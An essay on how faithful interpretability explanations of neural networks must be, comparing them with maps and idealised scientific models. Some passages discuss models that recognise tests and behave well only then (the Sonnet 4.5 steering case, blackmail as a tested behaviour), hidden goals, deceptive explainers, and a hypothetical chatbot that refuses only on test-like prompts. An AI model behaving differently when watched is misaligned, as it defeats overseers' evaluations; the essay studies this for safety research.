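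None of these studies gave people the same circuit at several levels of detail. The completeness scores for pruned attribution graphs do not measure whether an engineer would predict the model's behaviour better from a large graph, a small one or the few labelled boxes in the published diagram. The experiments mostly used correct models with wrong explanations, or flawed models with correct explanations. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the model and of the explanation independently, to see whether people notice bad reasoning when an explanation describes it accurately.

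### When the reader is a language model

A language model can read thousands of feature descriptions in the time a person needs to read two. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed prediction models specifically for language models to read. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote a program that makes predictions from tables of data, trying to improve both its accuracy and how well another language model, GPT-4o, could understand it.

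They measured understanding with 200 tests, of which the coding agent could use only 43 during its search. In each, GPT-4o saw a printed description of a fitted model, such as

$$y = 2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01$$

and had to answer a question about it. If $x_0$ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, for example, the model predicts 5.97. This is the same kind of test that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave to people.

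Legibility also mattered when GPT-4o interpreted the models. In one example, it could calculate a prediction from the equation but failed to work backwards from a prediction to an input, although the equation contained everything it needed. The most accurate existing method in the comparison passed 17% of the tests, while one of the new models was nearly as accurate and passed 71%. Giving the new models to AI agents that analyse data raised the agents' scores on a separate benchmark by 8% to 73%. GPT-4o also graded that benchmark, by comparing the agents' work with analyses by human experts.

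Singh and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4o in place of human readers and did not test whether people understand the new models. Other results suggest that how well an explanation works for a language model is a poor guide to how well it works for a person. Hong and Roth gave their prediction task to both people and language models, and the two groups' yes-or-no predictions matched only about 60% of the time. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model, about 15 for a stronger one, and 2 for people. (These gains are not strictly comparable, because the models worked on a wider set of explanations and could decline to guess.) A researcher who tested those explanations only on language models would have greatly overestimated their value to people.

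Researchers have begun to use language models to read descriptions of network features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which a language model had to choose, from several similar features, the one that would steer another model's response to a prompt. The first model was given descriptions of what activates each feature, either alone or with information about what the feature connects to later in the network. This task is demanding because it requires predicting the result of an intervention.

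An automated reader can also get the right answer without using the explanation. Barez and colleagues report that models trained to describe activations often seem to reconstruct the original text and infer their answers from it, and that the problem is severe. One possible check is to give the reader an explanation for a different prompt. If the reader's predictions stay just as good, they were based on prior knowledge about language models.

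Legibility to people matters less for the intermediate work, such as searching a graph with thousands of nodes. It still matters for the result, because whoever decides whether to release or change a model needs some way to check the automated reader's output. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the model should teach people how it works, in a conversation that adapts to what each person already understands. They hope people can learn concepts from the model that no human has yet formed.

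They also concede that this approach is less suited to high-stakes cases where the model might be deceptive. A model that tracks what its listener believes is as well placed to mislead as to explain clearly, and the listener could be satisfied either way. Testing the listener's predictions of the model's behaviour on new inputs would be a better check, provided that somebody other than the model chooses the inputs.

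## Should explanations be judged by the standard used for pictorial maps?

Cartographers who defend Berann's panoramas apply a lenient standard. A panorama may enlarge a summit or turn a mountain range, as long as people can still recognise the place and get a sense of where things are. The same standard would let researchers publish a partly false explanation of a network, provided the false parts did no harm to the people using it. Some philosophers of science defend a similar view of explanations of AI systems. Others hold that an explanation must match the steps the network takes. One leading research team judges explanations mainly by whether they help solve practical problems.

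### Accuracy and usefulness

*Maps, narratives, and abstraction*, an essay comparing maps with theories and histories, distinguishes whether a map is accurate, given its conventions, from whether it suits a particular user. An accurate map of railway hubs may be valuable to a military planner, but it won't help a birdwatcher. No map suits every purpose, so nobody can say which map of a place is best without knowing who will use it. The essay applies the same distinction to scientific theories, and adds that a theory should leave out factors that make no difference, to highlight the ones that do.

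Philosophers of science have often used maps in this way. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher argues that a map can be accurate about the things its conventions cover, while people's interests determine what is worth mapping. Ronald Giere, in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), holds that a map represents a place only in some respects and to some degree, for somebody's purposes. The geographer Mark Monmonier argues in *How to Lie with Maps* (1991) that a useful map has to distort, because showing everything would obscure what its readers need, and that people should therefore be more sceptical of maps. None of these books is about neural networks.

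Explanations of networks have few settled conventions. If a road map shows no motorway between two towns, there is normally none, but a missing arrow between two features in a pruned attribution graph may mean either that there is no influence between them or that the influence was too weak to keep. Readers who don't know the pruning rule can't tell which, so they can't judge whether the diagram is accurate on that point.

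### Falsehoods that help people understand

Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood in a scientific model an idealisation. The standard example is the ideal gas law:

$$PV = nRT$$

The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates a gas's pressure $P$ and volume $V$ to its amount $n$ and temperature $T$, where $R$ is a constant. It assumes that molecules never interact, which is false of every real gas. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, it gives a pressure of 0.985 atmospheres, while the van der Waals equation, which allows for interactions, gives 0.981. For the same gas at the same temperature in a quarter-litre container, the two equations give 98 and 61 atmospheres. The false assumption makes little difference in the first case but causes a serious error in the second, and physicists know in advance which case they are dealing with.

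Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that such falsehoods can contribute to genuine understanding. Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), defends even larger departures from the truth. One of her examples is a model that explains how vampire bats could evolve to share blood with hungry neighbours, by showing that bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect evolution, but including them would make the pattern much harder to see.

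Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, applies this idea to AI. His main example is LIME, a method that explains one decision at a time. For a rejected loan application, LIME makes many slightly altered copies, with a different salary or debt, and has the original system decide each one. It then fits a simple formula to those decisions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real application:

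$$\text{score} = w_1 \times \text{income} + w_2 \times \text{debt} + \dots$$

The properties with the largest weights are supposedly the ones that mattered most. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a program for telling wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background.

Critics object that this is a rationalisation. The simple formula works differently from the original system and sometimes disagrees with it, so readers may only think they understand the decision. Fleisher accepts that the formula is different and imperfect, but points out that the same is true of the ideal gas law, which still helps people understand gases. He argues that LIME, like a good idealisation, is simple enough to follow, shows what makes no difference, and focuses on the pattern people want to know about. A loan applicant, for example, usually cares more about small changes to income than about enormous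 ones.

The comparison is weakest on how distortions are flagged. Anyone competent to use the ideal gas law knows that molecules interact, and takes the false assumption that they don't as a signal that the interactions don't matter here. When LIME greys out part of a photograph, the viewer doesn't know whether that part mattered a little, a lot or not at all, which is why they asked for an explanation. They are in the same position as someone who sees Berann's rotated Tetons and has never seen a map of Wyoming.

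*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) offers a compromise. It accepts that explanations fitted after the fact can give people a general grasp of a model, but denies that they can show why the model does what it does. Fleisher claims that they can show this, so the compromise would not satisfy him. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) goes further and argues that explanations of current AI systems are too unlike scientific explanations for the comparison to work.

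Fleisher replies to such doubts that scientists also can study bat evolution and the climate only through imperfect models. They trust a model because it predicts well and fits the evidence, and he would judge LIME in the same way. He admits that methods like LIME often disagree with each other, so successful uses may be rare for now. But researchers can change one part of a network and run it again, which biologists can't do with a million years of bat evolution, so researchers who study networks have less excuse for relying on a model's general success.

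### When an idealisation fails

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, comes closest to judging explanations by the standard used for maps. Sullivan uses the London Underground map to introduce idealisation, then asks how a successful idealisation differs from a deceptive one.

One failure was a Dutch health institute's 2021 model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model treated pollution from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while pollution from farms could travel much further. Suppose a road and a farm are each 8 kilometres from a nature reserve, and each adds 10 units of nitrogen. The model would attribute all of the nitrogen to the farm. The modellers later dropped the limit because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. The limit would not have harmed estimates of a road's pollution within 5 kilometres.

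Sullivan judges explanations of AI by a strict theory from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which allows a model to distort only what makes no difference to the result. The paper turns this into tests. One requires the explanation's predictions $e$ to match the original system's decisions $b$ on every input:

$$e(x) = b(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

The other, the elimination test, applies to a single decision on an input with features $X$:

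$$b(X \setminus Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for every set } Y \text{ of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant}$$

If an explanation of a loan decision treats age and postcode as irrelevant, removing either or both must not change the decision. A system could also pass a looser version of either test by meeting it with high enough probability. Sullivan thinks this could be enough for engineers looking for faults, but not for an applicant who wants the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one.

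LIME and similar methods fail the first test. In a 2019 comparison, the best method matched the original system only about 85% of the time. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the elimination test, but suspected these methods would fail it too, because attackers have produced explanations that hide the most important feature. The verdict depends on which theory is chosen. Potochnik's bat model distorts things that make a difference, so it would fail the strict test even though she considers it a success.

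One remedy Sullivan considers is to use several imperfect explanations together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. Someone would have to decide how to weigh the explanations when they conflict, and ordinary readers might be overwhelmed, so this may suit only engineers who audit models.

### Faithfulness first

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead use models simple enough to read. According to Sullivan, Rudin's reason is that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". Fleisher explains that they can't be perfect because a readable explanation that matched the original system everywhere would be just as accurate as the original, so nobody would need the original. Rudin also argues that readable models are often about as accurate as black boxes. Similarly, a town planner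 could lay out streets on a grid so that visitors hardly need a map.

Her advice is practical for many decisions about loans or bail, where the data fit in a table, but much harder to follow for a chatbot. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports some progress on networks designed to be readable, but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most advanced models. Users of a readable model may also miss its mistakes. In the flat-pricing experiments, people who could see the whole formula were worse at correcting its errors than people who couldn't.

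Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't ask for simpler models, but they hold explanations of ordinary networks to a strict standard. An explanation should refer to things that are really in the network, trace causes from step to step, and make claims that evidence could refute. They compare a prediction without such an explanation to a prophecy from an oracle, which people can trust only because the oracle has been right before. They define a faithful explanation as one whose intermediate steps $s_i$ closely match the network's activations $x_i$ at each layer:

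$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{for every layer } i$$

LIME's formula has no intermediate steps to compare with the network's, so it can't meet this standard. A circuit diagram might, even if it leaves a lot out, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and think that good explanations compress what they describe. They do rule out explanations that reach the right answer by the wrong steps. By the same standard, a map that led visitors to the cathedral along invented streets would be bad.

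The main difficulty with requiring an explanation to describe the network's real steps is that several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests, as they did for the XOR network. The requirement then doesn't tell researchers which explanation to choose, but it still gives them a reason to look for a better test. They wouldn't have that reason if any useful explanation were acceptable.

### What if there is no short explanation?

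AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) doubts that an explanation of a leading model can be both short and faithful. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that people can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. That makes the explanation at least a billion times smaller than the model. If a model could be faithfully described in so little space, the essay argues, the model itself could probably have been far smaller.

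This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because nobody needs to explain the whole model in one paragraph. An explanation of how the model completes a sentence about Dallas can leave out almost everything else, just as a hiking map can leave out the next valley. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a network can do well on new inputs only if it has learned regularities, and regularities make a short description possible.

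The length of a complete description of a network's answers depends on the number of exceptions. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. If a network adds them correctly with 50 exceptions, one rule and a list of 50 mistakes describe its answers completely. With 5,000 exceptions, the rule hardly helps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise well, and say that their approach is hopeless without this conjecture. But they accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

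The essay's point about exceptions is harder to answer. AI Frontiers argues that much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and that the risks often lie in these cases. A short explanation is likely to leave them out and may also make readers less likely to look for them. The essay quotes the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that explaining something leads learners to search for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

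AI Frontiers favors studying patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems without tracking each molecule of air. The result would still be a simplification, so someone would have to decide what it could safely leave out.

### Judging by results

The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured its progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations. It now considers this a mistake. Nobody knew what a smaller error meant, or how small it had to be for the method to be useful. The team says it learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It now wants even attempts at complete reverse engineering to be judged by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error".

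Its main example is Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. In existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers weakened this recognition with a steering vector:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the model's list of activations, $v$ is a direction the Google DeepMind team obtained from two contrasting prompts, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that direction to remove. With this change, the rate rose to about 8%. The team understood very little of what happened inside the model, and features from sparse autoencoders had done no better than this simple method. The team concludes that partial understanding was enough.

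It was enough to show that the 0% couldn't be taken at face value, but not enough to interpret the 8%. That figure measures how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, but only if the steering vector removed that recognition and did nothing else. The post calls this a core difficulty. It also reports that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours being tested. To decide which result to trust, researchers have to know what each vector changed, which is a question about faithfulness.

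According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers who can use a "deception feature" to predict or change a model's behaviour have shown that the feature is useful, but not that the model represents deception. The paper argues that much research claims the second while demonstrating only the first, and asks researchers to state which standard they are meeting.

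Critics of the practical approach worry that it will push out research aimed at understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that requiring methods to beat simpler tools at changing a model's behaviour favours methods that can do this, whether or not anyone learns anything from them. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of their theories. The team replies that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that too many already do.

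The team also argues that a practical test can measure understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The exercise has a known answer, so a false explanation would fail. But the team warns that a test can be too easy. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on such a test and still miss every lie that matters.

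### Known and unknown purposes

People who defend useful falsehoods usually have a particular use in mind. The designer of a tourist map knows roughly what visitors will do with it, and can sacrifice accurate walking times to make the churches recognisable. Explanations of AI systems have more varied readers. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) argues that whether an explanation is good depends on the goal, the person and the context.

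Sullivan shows how an explanation can suit one purpose but mislead when used for another. A rejected loan applicant may want to know why the program rejected her, or what she can do about it. Suppose the program took 30 points off her score for being a woman and 20 for her debt, and she fell 15 points short. Telling her to pay off her debt is good advice, because doing so would get her the loan, but as an explanation of the decision it leaves out the larger cause, which is also the one she could challenge in court. Sullivan would allow the omission only if the lender made clear that it was giving advice.

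Readers also apply explanations to new cases. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026), which compares explanations of AI with maps, points out that a map covers a single territory while a concept usually applies to many cases. Readers may apply a feature label such as "Texas" to any later prompt, and the researchers who chose the label can't know which one.

### Telling readers what is wrong

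A distortion does less harm if readers know about it. Sullivan thinks the ideal gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it departs from the truth. Most people who receive explanations of AI systems have no comparable training, so somebody has to tell them where those explanations are distorted.

A general warning probably isn't enough. A driver who reads "not to scale" knows to distrust every length on a map, but not what any of the lengths should be. The LineDrive maps print each road's real distance beside it, which corrects the distortion where it matters. Specific warnings also helped in the flat-pricing experiments, where seeing the formula did no harm to people who had been told what was unusual about a flat. A useful note on a circuit diagram would likewise be specific, perhaps giving the share of the influence that the diagram accounts for and the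 kinds of prompt on which it fails.

Researchers can disclose only the distortions they know about. Berann knew which way the Tetons faced when he turned them. But someone who misnames a feature after reading ten examples believes the name is right, so they won't warn readers about it. Error nodes in an attribution graph do give readers a warning, because they mark where the researchers know something is missing.

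The person explaining may also prefer not to draw attention to the gaps. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that people want an explanation to help them understand how a system reached its decision, not to persuade them that the decision was right. It therefore treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. Gaps can also be hidden unintentionally. Barez and colleagues warn that automated tools can produce explanations that seem rigorous but are incomplete, or fitted to what the user appears to want, and that researchers may trust them too much.

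### Errors in the wrong place

Most measures of faithfulness average over many cases, but readers apply an explanation to particular cases. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) shows that an explanation can be faithful across a range of similar cases and still be wrong in the ones its wording picks out. Suppose a bank explains a rejection by the applicant's high debt. Among 100 similar applicants, the explanation predicts the right decision for all 90 with lower debts but for only five of the ten with equally high debts. It is right 95% of the time overall, but no better than chance for someone with a high debt. The paper adds a constraint that prevents this. With the constraint, a small average error was usually a reliable sign that the explanation was right where people would use it.

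Mapmakers can partly avoid this problem by guessing where their readers will go and giving that area more room, as Yoshida did with the centre of Akita. But in an explanation of a language model, the compressed part might cover the one kind of request that somebody will try to exploit.

Errors matter less if people soon find them, as hikers often can by comparing a panorama with the landscape in front of them. Map users don't always find them, though, and even experienced Underground passengers still choose routes using the misleading lengths on the Tube map. Readers of an explanation of a network's internals have even less to check it against. If the model does what they expected, they still don't know whether it did so for the reason given.

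### One diagram in a lesson and in a safety case

Suppose researchers want to explain why a chatbot refuses to help with burglaries. They publish a diagram with an arrow from a box labelled "harmful request" to a box labelled "refuse". In the network, the refusal feature becomes active when its total input is at least 8. The "harmful request" feature supplies 6. Another feature, which is active when a prompt looks like a test, supplies 4. The researchers left this second feature out because it was active on all of their prompts and didn't seem specific to burglaries.

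| Situation | Input from "harmful request" | Input from "looks like a test" | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompt | 6 | 4 | 10 | Refuses |
| Ordinary use | 6 | 0 | 6 | Helps |

A lecturer shows the diagram to students who are learning what a circuit is. They see how one feature can affect another, and they correctly predict the model's answers to the prompts in the exercise. Fleisher points out that students of Newton's mechanics gain real understanding of why objects fall, although relativity is more accurate. The lecturer's students are in a similar position. A student who takes the diagram too literally loses only a mark, and the lecturer can explain that the real network has other inputs, which a later course can add.

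The omission is acceptable given the lesson's purpose, but it would not be if the lecturer then asked how the chatbot treats burglars in real life, because the students would all give the wrong answer.

Now suppose the company that made the chatbot puts the same diagram in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to release. The diagram is supposed to show that the model will refuse to help burglars once the public can use it. It predicts every test result correctly, but the model will help burglars after release. The researchers left out a feature that made no difference within the tests because it was always active, but that feature is inactive in ordinary use. The Sonnet 4.5 results suggest that this is a realistic danger.

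Some of the usual checks would miss the problem. If the researchers ablate "harmful request" on a test prompt, the total falls to 4 and the refusal stops, which seems to confirm the diagram. The elimination test can catch the problem by removing the parts that the diagram leaves out. The total then falls to 6, the refusal stops, and the diagram fails. But this works only if the researchers set the missing feature's activation to zero or to its value from ordinary conversations. If they use its average over the test prompts, the feature still supplies 4 and the diagram passes.

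Disclosing omissions is also less useful in the safety case than in the lesson. Students need only a note that the diagram omits some inputs. A safety reviewer can learn from that note that the argument is incomplete, but not whether the omission could conceal a danger. The reviewer needs evidence that the omitted parts can't change the outcome, and the company can't get that evidence from the diagram.

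Rare exceptions create a similar difference. Suppose a better diagram is right about 999 harmful requests in every 1,000. Students would probably never notice the exception. But if the public makes a million such requests a month, the diagram is wrong about 1,000 of them, assuming people choose their wording at random. The real number would be higher, because someone who finds a wording that works will use it again and tell others. The mistakes may also stay hidden, because people who get the harmful advice they wanted have no reason to report it.

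To support a safety case by itself, an explanation would have to cover these exceptions. Barez and colleagues recommend research aimed at complete understanding for anyone whose main goal is to guarantee the absence of harmful behaviour in the long term. They add that the results of this research so far come mainly from small, controlled settings, and that it is unclear whether they will carry over to the most advanced models. For now, the company could use its diagram to choose its next tests, such as burglary prompts disguised as ordinary conversations, but it would still have to run those tests.
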